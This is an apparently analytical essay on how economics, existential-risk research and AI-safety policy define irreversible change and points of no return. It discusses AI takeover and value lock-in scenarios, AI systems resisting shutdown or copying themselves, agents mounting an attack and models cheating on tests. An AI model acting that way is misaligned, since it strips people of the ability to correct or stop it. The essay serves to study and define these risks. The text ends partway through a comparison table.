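Unruh thought carbon lock-in was persistent but not permanent, though he suspected that escaping it would take a push from outside the system. The history of solar power partly supports his view. Governments, notably Germany's, paid high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, manufacturers learned to make cheaper panels, and increasing returns began to favor solar.

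### Escapes from lock-in

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved the change in 1963 anyway, and at five in the morning on 3 September 1967 drivers across the country switched to the right. The switch cost roughly 630 million kronor, much of it for new signs, altered junctions and buses with doors on the right.

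No driver could have switched sides of the road alone, and an ordinary subsidy would not have helped, because the first driver to accept it would have met oncoming traffic. An order that applied to everyone at the same moment solved the problem. Switching later would have been harder because the number of cars was growing quickly.

Railway companies in the southern United States did something similar without a government order. In 1886 they moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days so that their trains could run on northern lines. Spain also has a wider gauge than its neighbour, but Puffert reports that an estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has prevented conversion.

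Britain's small coal wagons were harder to get rid of because the collieries owned many of them, the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and a few large wagons saved little until most of the small ones had gone. They disappeared only after the state nationalised both industries in the late 1940s. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott calculated that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society as a whole. Another historian, Van Vleck, argued that the small wagons suited local conditions. Whether keeping them was a third-degree error depends on what it would have cost to change the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

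Leaded petrol took longer to phase out. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the US government started to restrict it fifty years later. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its sharpest cut in lead would cost refiners about $600 million in the first full year and bring nearly $8 billion in benefits. The United States banned the fuel for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

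Countries could stop using leaded petrol one at a time, which made the change easier than Sweden's. But a practice can be reversible even if the harm it does each year is permanent. Lead from exhausts is still in the soil near old roads, and people whose brains it damaged in childhood did not recover after the switch to unleaded petrol.

These examples are a biased sample, because escapes from lock-in are easier to notice than contests that ended before anyone recorded the alternative. They do show that the strength of a market's lock-in is little evidence of whether an authority with power over everyone could weaken it.

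Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, apply Arthur's idea to AI but use a stricter standard. They call a social change practically irreversible if reversing it is beyond "the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group." Their example is electricity, which societies could not now give up without a catastrophic loss of life. Sweden's driving side would not count as practically irreversible, since the Swedish state changed it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's concept of lock-in to people who delegate their thinking to AI.

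### Choices that destroy options

Two papers from 1974 treat a choice as irreversible if it removes options that the decision-maker would otherwise have had. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* studies the same kind of decision in more general terms. This kind of irreversibility doesn't require increasing returns, and a single landowner can cause it by cutting down a forest.

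Suppose a project pays 10 now. Later, with equal probability, it either pays another 20 or loses 40, and by then everyone knows which.

If people can undo the project for free, they drop it only if the news is bad, so it is worth 10 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 20. If they cannot undo it, it is worth 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 = 0. If they wait for the news before deciding, they give up the first 10 but avoid the loss, so waiting is worth ½ × 20 = 10.

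They should therefore go ahead if they can undo the project and wait if they cannot, even though the project's own costs and benefits are the same in both cases. Someone who replaced the uncertain future with its average, a certain loss of 10, would never expect to start the project later. They would therefore value waiting at 0, the same as going ahead irreversibly, when waiting is actually worth 10. Arrow and Fisher showed that the argument for holding back applies even to a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, and Henry showed that planning by averages leads people to choose irreversible projects too often.

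Most choices lie between these extremes, because people can undo them at a price. If undoing this project costs 12, going ahead is worth 20 − ½ × 12 = 14, which is still more than waiting is worth. Going ahead and waiting are worth the same when undoing costs 20.

Arthur's model shows why the cost of undoing a project is hard to judge in advance. The relevant cost is the one at the time the harm is discovered, and under increasing returns it rises with every new adopter. A government could approve a technology when withdrawal would cost 5, learn three years later that the technology causes a loss of 40, and find that withdrawal now costs 50. It would then prefer to accept the loss, and a choice that was reversible at first would have become irreversible while the government waited for evidence.

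### Gradual adoption of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case a disaster happens at some unknown date, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, because removing language models from schools may be impossible even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

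Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to start with sectors where the possible damage is small and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. In one sector the new technology produces 2 a year and the old one 1, so switching gains 1. If the new technology is harmful, disaster has a 10% chance of striking in any year. If it strikes, the sector has a 50% chance of being stuck with damage of 4 a year, which grows as the technology improves. People discount the future at 5% a year, the old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 2%. The total loss from being stuck is then about 92, and the sector should switch only when the probability that the technology is harmful has fallen below 22%.

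If the new technology improves by 4% a year, the loss from being stuck is 225, because the damage grows faster too, and the sector should wait until the probability is below 9%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption, with a possible exception early on. A short delay loses little when the benefits stretch far into the future, while a permanent mistake does more damage.

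In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this. If governments cannot impose such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough would still help.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that, once a disaster happens, the damage outweighs the technology's benefits. It also depends on measuring all damage in lost goods, which is a poor way to value human extinction. The most controversial assumption has been that society learns about the danger simply because time passes, at the same speed whether everyone or nobody uses the technology.

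### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that it is often unrealistic. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without releasing a product. People learn nothing from a delay if they can discover harms only by using AI.

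In Gans's model the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. On average the first period brings a loss of 2. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and if people can withdraw it, the second period is worth 6 on average. The total is 4, so even a pessimist should adopt at once. Ignoring discounting, this holds up to a 50% chance of harm. (Gans's draft has a sign error in the general formula for this limit.)

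Gans agrees that there is reason to be cautious if people cannot withdraw AI. He finds that partial adoption can then be best because people learn from it, despite the early losses.

The project that pays 10 now and 20 or −40 later shows how much depends on the way people learn. The last row adds a trial at a tenth of the full scale, which nobody can undo but which reveals everything:

| Choice now | Time reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
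|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, able to undo | 20 | 20 |
| Go ahead, unable to undo | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Small trial | 9 | 9 |

The trial earns 1 now. It also gives access to the 20 if the news is good and loses 4 if the news is bad. It is almost as good as waiting in one case and far better in the other. But a small trial might miss the harm. Under Gans's assumption, a trial at one-tenth scale would detect it only one time in ten. The best irreversible choice would then be to adopt at three-quarters of full scale, which would be worth only 1.25.

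Some dangers of AI, such as a model's tendency to cheat on tests, probably show up in small trials. Others, such as mass unemployment or the decay of public debate, may appear only when millions of people use the technology, and by then withdrawal is harder. Neither waiting nor a trial helps much with those harms, and making withdrawal easier in advance would be more useful.

Gans wrote about AI as a prediction tool and about familiar harms such as automation and misinformation. He set aside catastrophic risks as a concern about future, more general systems. His argument about the value of learning by use doesn't apply to a harm so large that nobody is left to respond. Still, Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause proposal rests on a similar point, and people learned from running agents that these systems could mount an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

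### The sunk costs of restraint

Restraint can be irreversible too, as Robert Pindyck argued about environmental policy in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy to reduce it may force companies to buy equipment whose cost they can't recover if the danger turns out to be small, so there is also a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends on how large the damage and the unrecoverable spending would be.

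The same applies to government limits on AI. Inspectors, secure facilities and monitoring equipment cost money that nobody gets back. People may permanently lose benefits they would have had in the meantime, such as an earlier medical treatment. Companies may also give up on research they expect regulators to block. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it looked as if product liability law might be extended.

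In the example, waiting was worth 10. If it requires an enforcement system that costs 4, it is worth 6, and if the system costs more than 10, waiting is worse than going ahead irreversibly. If the restraint itself turns out to be permanent, because no later government can repeal it or the people with the necessary skills have left, society avoids the loss of 40 but never gains the 20, so waiting is worth nothing even before subtracting its costs.

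Restraint is therefore most valuable when its designers plan how it will end. A limit that expires after two years unless legislators renew it keeps the option of going ahead, although companies may bet that it will lapse and prepare for that. A limit tied to evidence, such as a safety test that a model must pass, has no expiry date, but it keeps the option open only if someone is developing the test.

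## What do AI safety writers mean by irreversible?

AI safety writers worry about irreversible changes, meaning those that nobody could undo at any price or that some people could undo but never will. Economists, by contrast, can usually put a price on undoing a choice.

In one imaginary case, a council of twelve people takes control of the whole world, with loyal AI systems as its police and army. Nobody outside the council can remove it. The council could restore free elections at any time by a simple vote, but its members enjoy their position and pick successors who agree with them, so the vote never happens. Whether the council's rule counts as irreversible depends on which AI safety writer's definition is used.

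### Existential catastrophe

The strictest definitions come from research on existential risk. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in 2002 for outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, use a shorter version, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a bad future in which people survive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes.

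In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tested Bostrom's definition on such a regime. In their first version, humanity has no chance of escape, and the regime lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover rather than the eruption. They then gave humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover no longer counts as a catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event that people want to prevent. But if it does count and humanity later escapes, the definition has included a loss that was never permanent. The council raises the same difficulty, because one vote would restore everything.

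Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100 and permanent rule by the council is worth nothing. Just before the takeover, there is an 80% chance of a free future, so the expected value is 80. Afterwards, there is a 3% chance that some later council holds the vote, so the expected value is 3. The takeover is a catastrophe even if the council eventually reforms. If the last chance of reform then disappears, the expected value falls from 3 to 0, which is another catastrophe.

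This solves the problem of permanence, but it requires people to agree on the probabilities. Someone who thinks the council has a 40% chance of reforming would estimate that the expected value falls only by half, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say how large a "large fraction" is.

The alternative is to go by the value actually lost. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. If only actual losses count, an observer shortly afterwards cannot be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still be short-lived. Trivial acts could also count as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road might change which people are later born, and so lead to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this implication only "arguably a little strange", but it is a serious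 drawback for anyone trying to date a point of no return, because the date could fall on an event whose importance nobody could have recognised.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Ord also defines lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The council's twelve members could easily end its rule, but this would be almost impossible for the other eight billion people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) reject Ord's definition in *AGI and Lock-in* because applying it requires deciding whose options count. This is especially hard if the ruler is an AI system built to dislike certain changes. Such a system may be physically able to abolish the constitution it defends, but it is unclear whether that counts as an option.

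Their own definition does not depend on the answer. A feature of the world becomes locked in when there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Likelihood is judged by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict things like the weather. This observer might expect 200 of 1,000 civilisations to end up under a permanent dictatorship on the eve of the council's takeover, and 970 of 1,000 just after it. The takeover is therefore a lock-in event, even though the council could vote itself out of office at any time.

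A weakness of this approach, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, is that a fall in uncertainty is not enough to show that anything has gone wrong. A society that rashly fixes its first idea of a good constitution can be as predictable as one that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument, yet only the rash one seems to have made a mistake. Good outcomes, such as a lasting guarantee of basic rights, can also become locked in.

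They also argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technically possible, in three steps.

An institution would first have to preserve its values exactly. It could store an AI mind that understands them and consult it about new situations, which is more informative than consulting an old text. Keeping several copies protects the stored data from errors. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

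The institution would then have to act on those values. Earlier regimes depended on soldiers and officials who had their own wishes, but AI systems could replace these people. If an AI system's goals drifted as it learned, the institution could have a fresh copy of the original version check the newer version's decisions.

Finally, the institution would have to survive. With uncontested economic and military power, it could keep copies of itself all over the planet and prevent rivals from arming. A world government would also face no threat from other countries, unlike Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which other countries defeated after 12 years.

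Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid. They are less certain of the middle one because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. They are especially confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years if it were willing to stagnate. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

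These are claims about what is possible, not predictions. They also depend on the large assumption that most of the great powers have agreed to set up and arm such an institution. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues do not expect ordinary politics to continue and think misaligned AI systems might rule instead.

### MacAskill's persistent path-dependence

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), some of the scenarios that most worry the philosopher William MacAskill involve rulers who could change their minds and reform society; "it's just that they won't". A definition that requires a state nobody can leave, as the word "lock-in" suggests, would exclude these scenarios.

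MacAskill is also dissatisfied with defining lock-in as a state that lasts. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might keep changing, yet which country won could still affect everything that followed. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but it sets no threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers the term persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future will be.

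A takeover like the council's meets these conditions. A dictator might give up power or think carefully about ethics, so the takeover does not settle the future completely. But dictators usually want to stay in power, and nobody can force them to listen to opposing arguments. With advanced technology, they could design the next generation to approve of them and would then not need surveillance.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If the events of this century cut the variance by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 might put the chance of the good outcome at about 79% or about 21%, instead of 50%. That is a large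 shift, but much would still be undecided. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, with no calculation given.

He also describes "lock-in escape velocity", a way temporary power could become permanent. A world government secures its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40, and so on.

The process depends on the regime becoming less likely to fall at each stage. If it has a 10% chance of falling in every stage, it has only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which together last about 10,000 years, and it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. To reach escape velocity, a government therefore has to both survive its first decade and use that decade to make its later fall less likely.

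MacAskill concludes that the "point of no return" might come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and that reaching escape velocity may already be possible. He suggests that the American founders may have reached it, if the United States wins a race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into the institutions that follow. But many people could still change whether those events happen, so an early event like the founding makes an outcome more likely without removing anyone's chance to prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues likewise accept that values could become locked in gradually rather than at a sharp moment.

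### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks the book mixes up two processes: conquest of the world by an immortal power with fixed values, and competition among many groups until the values that help them win become the most common. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions rely on conquest, and Hanson thinks they need more than immortality. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change. Software doesn't age, but people keep rewriting it and it stops working properly. The only scenario he considers remotely adequate is a single AI system improving so fast that it overpowers everyone else, and he is sceptical of that.

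Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that supports Hanson on immortality. It suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. But their argument does not rely on long life alone. An institution run by AI could restore the original system from a backup and use it to check whether the institution still follows its original aims, which no city can do with its founders. The dispute is about whether an AI system can learn about a changing world without changing its values. Hanson thinks there are good reasons to doubt it, and Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument uncertain.

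Hanson also objects to the remedy proposed in MacAskill's book, a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, along with limits on competition between cultures. He argues that a central power strong enough to enforce those limits could itself freeze the world's values, probably faster than competition would. The council might have begun as such a power, with a mandate to keep humanity's options open.

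### Practically irreversible change

Writers who study nearer and more ordinary changes use weaker definitions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard is that no motivated group could reverse the change. They build on work by Verbruggen, who defines an irreversible change as one that has long-lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add "practically" to "irreversible" because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory.

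Some AI safety writers describe two ways in which a technology can have irreversible effects. People may come to depend on it, as with electricity, or it may permanently change incentives, as nuclear weapons did for wars between great powers. These writers also think mass surveillance could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments, but that politics will matter more than technology in determining whether it does.

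The standard's phrase "any motivated group" is ambiguous when applied to the council, which has the knowledge and resources to end its own rule but doesn't want to. The dictatorship is practically irreversible if the phrase covers only groups that actually want the change, since none of them can bring it about, but reversible if it also covers groups that could do so if they wanted to.

A simpler definition is based only on stability. An observer chooses a feature of the world and the range within which it counts as unchanged. The feature is locked in if it stays in that range for a long time. For the council, the feature might be a political freedom score that stays between 0 and 5 out of 100 for two centuries.

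Anyone with good records can apply this test, and two observers who agree on the limits will get the same answer. But applying it requires either a long wait or a forecast. The test also doesn't show whether people could have ended the stability. Driving on the left in Sweden would have passed the test for generations, but the state ended it in one morning.

### Official definitions of loss of control

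Governments and their advisers more often talk about losing control of AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that the definitions differ on whether people could regain control.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The loss need not be permanent. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, because its definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that ignores its operator's instruction to answer in French.

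The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, has changed its definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose a government could stop a rogue system only by shutting down the national power grid for a month. The path to regaining control would be clear but extremely costly, so the case fits the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one. If an easy method of stopping the system exists but nobody knows it, only the 2025 definition fits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the phrase about a clear path.

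In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates the two halves of the new definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system and then removing it. If it would be impossible, no such plan can help, and the situation is locked in indefinitely, though not necessarily fatal. Governments can move some cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by preparing, for example by installing physical switches that let people cut the power quickly. The same rogue system could therefore be past the point of no return in a country without the switches but not in one that has them.

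Stix and colleagues propose a scale with two axes, severity and persistence, and plot 12 scenarios from the literature on it. Deviations, at the low end, do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control, in the middle, is very damaging and hard, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control, at the top, is permanent and ends in extinction. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. As a result, the scale has no obvious place for a permanent outcome that people survive.

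The council's takeover is not a loss of control under either wording in the International AI Safety Report, because the AI systems do exactly what the council wants. But it might make little difference to everyone else whether the systems obey the twelve council members or nobody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that work on the subject often doesn't define control, and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption by AI can be enough. The Singapore Consensus also includes cases in which people give up control passively.

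### Soft and hard points of no return

In online discussions of AI safety, people distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but no longer want to, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships rely on them. People who draw this distinction expect the soft point to come first and think it is about as hard to recover from. In a small example of such attachment, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025 after releasing GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers because people liked it. However, that was a commercial decision about one product and doesn't show what a government would do in an emergency.

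Writers who count the loss of political will as a point of no return mean that AI interests have captured governments so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remains. They don't mean a temporary lack of interest. This is their reply to the objection that political will can come back, since governments that refuse to restrain AI this year may change their minds after an accident, an election or a wave of unemployment.

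The objection that political will fluctuates is weaker the sooner the hard point follows, because the will to act may return too late. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it returns. The chance that it returns in time is 89% if the hard point is ten years away, but only 49% if it is three years away. Someone who requires at least an 80% chance of success would call the soft point a point of no return in the second case but not in the first.

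### Outcomes, powers and measurements

The definitions differ mainly in whether they concern how things will turn out or what people are able to do:

| Definition | Concerns | Does the council's rule qualify? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of potential | Outcomes | Unclear, since one vote would end it | The whole future |
| Loss of expected value | Outcomes | Yes | Forecasts and agreed values |
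| Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty | Outcomes | Yes | Forecasts |
| Persistent path-dependence | Outcomes | Yes | Forecasts and agreed values |
| Stability within set limits | Outcomes | Yes, once it has lasted long enough | Records over a long period |
| "Almost impossible to change" | Power to act | Yes for outsiders, no for the council | A list of who can do what |
| Practically irreversible change | Power to act | Depends on the meaning of "motivated" | The cost and means of reversal |
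| Loss of control (2026 wording) | Power to act | No, the council controls the AI | Tests of whether people can regain control, and at what cost |
| Hard point of no return | Power to act | No, the council can turn the AI off | Tests of whether shutdown works |
| Soft point of no return | Willingness to act | Yes | Polls, votes and political behaviour |

Kokotajlo's point of no return belongs with the definitions about power, since it is the date on which a particular group loses its influence.

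Researchers can already measure parts of what those definitions require. The Singapore Consensus recommends tracking abilities that would help an AI system escape control, such as copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. It treats the results as evidence about separate abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Shutdown tests can also make the risk look smaller than it is, since the council's AI systems would pass every shutdown test the council ran.

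## Can one definition cover all three?

One LessWrong reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The reviewer gave the example of a falling 1 kg ball. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it.

Suppose a net can catch the ball only if the ball's momentum is at most 49 kg·m/s. Gravity adds 9.8 kg·m/s every second, so the net works for the first five seconds of the fall. A net twice as strong works for ten. Whether there is a point of no return also depends on the height of the drop. Ignoring air resistance, a ball dropped from 200 metres lands after 6.4 seconds, so the weaker net has a point of no return at five seconds, while the stronger one works all the way down.

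Nobody can therefore find the point of no return first and then buy a net to suit it. A government that reads a forecast putting AI's point of no return in 2032 has the same problem, because the date depends partly on which laws it is prepared to pass.

Kokotajlo agreed, but thought most readers already knew this. He pointed out that his essay had tied the point of no return to a "we", a group with some influence to lose. That specifies who is acting but not what they can do, and the same people might own either net.

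### Does a gradual decline have a date?

The critic also made a stronger claim, that people lose influence over real events continuously, with no identifiable day on which the last of it is gone. On this view, a historian could date an AI takeover but not the point of no return. A pessimist about alignment should then think that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

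Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss from the influence the group has now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone, however much the group had before. This suits someone planning a career, who can't change what happened in 1960. But it makes the date depend on when someone asks. Suppose the best achievable chance of a good outcome was 60% in 2020, is 20% in 2026 and will be 5% in 2032. Someone in 2020 could reasonably have put the point of no return at 2026, while someone in 2026 would put it at 2032.

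A fixed probability avoids this, though the critic is right that the decline can be smooth. In the climate model of Aengenheyster and colleagues, the slowest programme's chance of meeting the 2 °C limit falls smoothly from about 95% to 47% as its start moves from 2022 to 2040. A government still has a deadline, but the date depends on the probability it chooses.

The closer together the deadlines for different probabilities are, the closer the point of no return is to a single date. Here the deadlines for 90% and 50% are 14 years apart. If they were a few weeks apart, people would agree on the date almost regardless of how much risk they accepted.

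### Viability theory

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, already has most of the necessary concepts. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) starts with a system that changes over time, controls that people can use to influence it, and a set of desirable states. The viability kernel is the set of states from which people can use the controls to keep the system in desirable states forever. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which they can use the controls to bring the system to the target.

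*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) applies the theory to hake and anchovy off Peru, where a desirable state has enough fish in the sea and a large enough catch. A simpler, invented fishery shows how the two sets differ. Each year the stock grows by 20%, and then the boats take their catch. A year is desirable if the boats catch at least 30 tonnes and leave at least 100 tonnes in the sea.

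A stock of 150 tonnes grows by 30 tonnes a year, so the boats can take 30 tonnes a year forever. The viability kernel consists of all stocks of 150 tonnes or more. A stock of 140 tonnes looks healthy, but it grows by only 28 tonnes in the first year, and if the boats keep taking 30, it falls below 100 tonnes in the ninth year.

The owners can rescue the stock by keeping the boats in port. A stock of 125 tonnes grows to 150 in one year without fishing. If the owners can afford to lose one year's catch, the capture basin of the kernel therefore starts at 125 tonnes. A stock that began at 140 tonnes is just above that level after five years of fishing and below it after six, so the owners' last chance to close the fishery comes after the fifth year. If they can afford to lose three years' catch, the capture basin starts at about 87 tonnes, and their last chance comes after the tenth year.

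Kittel and colleagues call states "trenches" if the desirable region can never again be reached from them. A fishery is in such a state once the last fish is gone, because closing it can no longer help.

They also applied the theory to a model of the world with three quantities: excess carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Governments can halve the basic rate of growth, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or do both. In the model, the world of about 2015 has a limited time to choose between two paths. It can stay within the limits by restraining growth for ever, or exceed the carbon limit for a while and reach a state in which renewables are so cheap that no further policy is necessary. If governments could not get the growth rate below about 2.95% a year, they could no longer choose to stay within the limits for ever.

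Several of the model's parameters are rough guesses, so the model illustrates the method and is not a forecast. An indefinite ban on advanced AI would have the same drawback as the permanent restraint on growth, because someone would have to enforce it forever.

### A common definition

A system passes the point of no return when it leaves the capture basin. The target, K, is the set of states in which the wanted outcome can last. The controls, U, are the available interventions, meaning the actions that a named group could really take. In symbols:

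point of no return = the first time t at which x(t) is outside Capt_U(K)

Leaving the basin is final by construction. If any available intervention could bring the system back in, the system would still be inside.

The target must include only states that can last, because some systems can briefly return to a desirable state and then leave it permanently. For example, a government has not regained control of a rogue AI system if it switches the system off for a week but then has to switch it back on because hospitals need it.

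This version assumes that people can predict exactly what each intervention will do. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, extend the theory to systems affected by chance. They calculate the highest probability that any strategy can keep the system within the limits, by finding the best action in the last period, then in the period before it, and so on back to the present. A state is viable at a confidence level β, such as 90%, if this probability is at least β. The point of no return is then the first time at which the best achievable probability of the wanted outcome falls below β.

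Van Zalinge and colleagues built their climate deadline on this theory and treated temporary failure in two ways. In one version, it is too late when the climate will spend more than a set number of years outside the safe range. In the other, it is too late when the climate will be outside that range in 2100. A world that is too hot from 2050 to 2095 could fail the first test and pass the second.

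The length of time also matters, as a game adapted from an example by Doyen and De Lara shows. A token starts on the middle of three squares. Each turn, the player has to move it one square left or right. The wind then has a 1% chance of blowing it one square left and a 1% chance of blowing it one square right. The player loses if the token leaves the board. From an end square, she moves to the middle, where no gust can blow the token off. From the middle, she has to move to an end, where the wind has a 1% chance of blowing it off.

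With the best play, she has a 90% chance of surviving 20 turns and an 82% chance of surviving 40. (Doyen and De Lara give 67% for 40 turns because their formula for the middle square swaps two probabilities.) If she requires a 90% chance of survival, a 20-turn game is still winnable, but a 40-turn game is past the point of no return before her first move. If the game never ends, she is certain to lose. Keeping control of AI forever therefore requires the risk to keep falling, as does MacAskill's escape velocity.

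When the outcome depends on chance, the term "no return" is too strong. If a group sets the threshold at a 50% chance of success and its best efforts would now give it only 15%, it has passed the point of no return but could still succeed. When the alternative is extinction, a 15% chance is well worth pursuing.

If people always use the best available intervention, this probability rises and falls with luck but stays the same on average. A steady, predictable decline therefore means that they are doing something worse, such as waiting, and that their loss of influence partly reflects missed opportunities.

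The definition can also handle people who could act but won't, such as the imaginary council of twelve that rules the world. It treats other people's choices as part of the system rather than as interventions available to the group. The council can restore elections with a vote, so it has not passed a point of no return. For everyone else, the vote is an event with perhaps a 3% chance of happening, so they have passed the point unless they would accept odds that low.

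Outcome-based definitions of irreversibility still have a separate use. An asteroid hitting the Earth would cause an enormous loss of expected value even if there was never a time when anyone could have prevented it.

### What a stronger intervention buys

In the ice-sheet equation, dx/dt = p + x − x³, x climbs from −1 towards +1 as the ice melts. The boundary of the capture basin is x = 0 if people can lower the pressure p only to 0, and it moves to about 0.21 if they can lower p to −0.2.

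That move gains little time. With p at 0.4, x takes about 17 units of time to reach 0 but only another 0.4 to reach 0.21, because the collapse is fast by then. For the falling ball, doubling the strength of the net doubled the time. No general rule connects the strength of an intervention with the delay it allows.

Pushing p below −0.385 removes the point of no return only if people can hold it there for long enough. With p at −0.4, bringing x back from 1 to 0 takes about 17 units of time. If people can hold p there for only 10 units, they can save the ice only if x is below about 0.59 when they start, so there is still a point of no return.

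Pressure often builds gradually instead of jumping to a new level. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) analyses this case and finds that the more slowly the pressure changes, the longer a system can still be rescued after it has lost its stable state. In the ice equation, if p is already rising slowly, cutting its speed to an eighth roughly doubles the time available for rescue. If AI development behaved similarly, slowing it would both delay reaching the threshold and leave more time to react afterwards, but nobody has shown that it does.

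### The three fields compared

The same definition fits all three fields, but they fill in its terms very differently:

| | Climate science | Economics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Ice, reefs, forests, global temperature | The technology or rule that people use | Who or what can direct AI systems and the institutions that rely on them |
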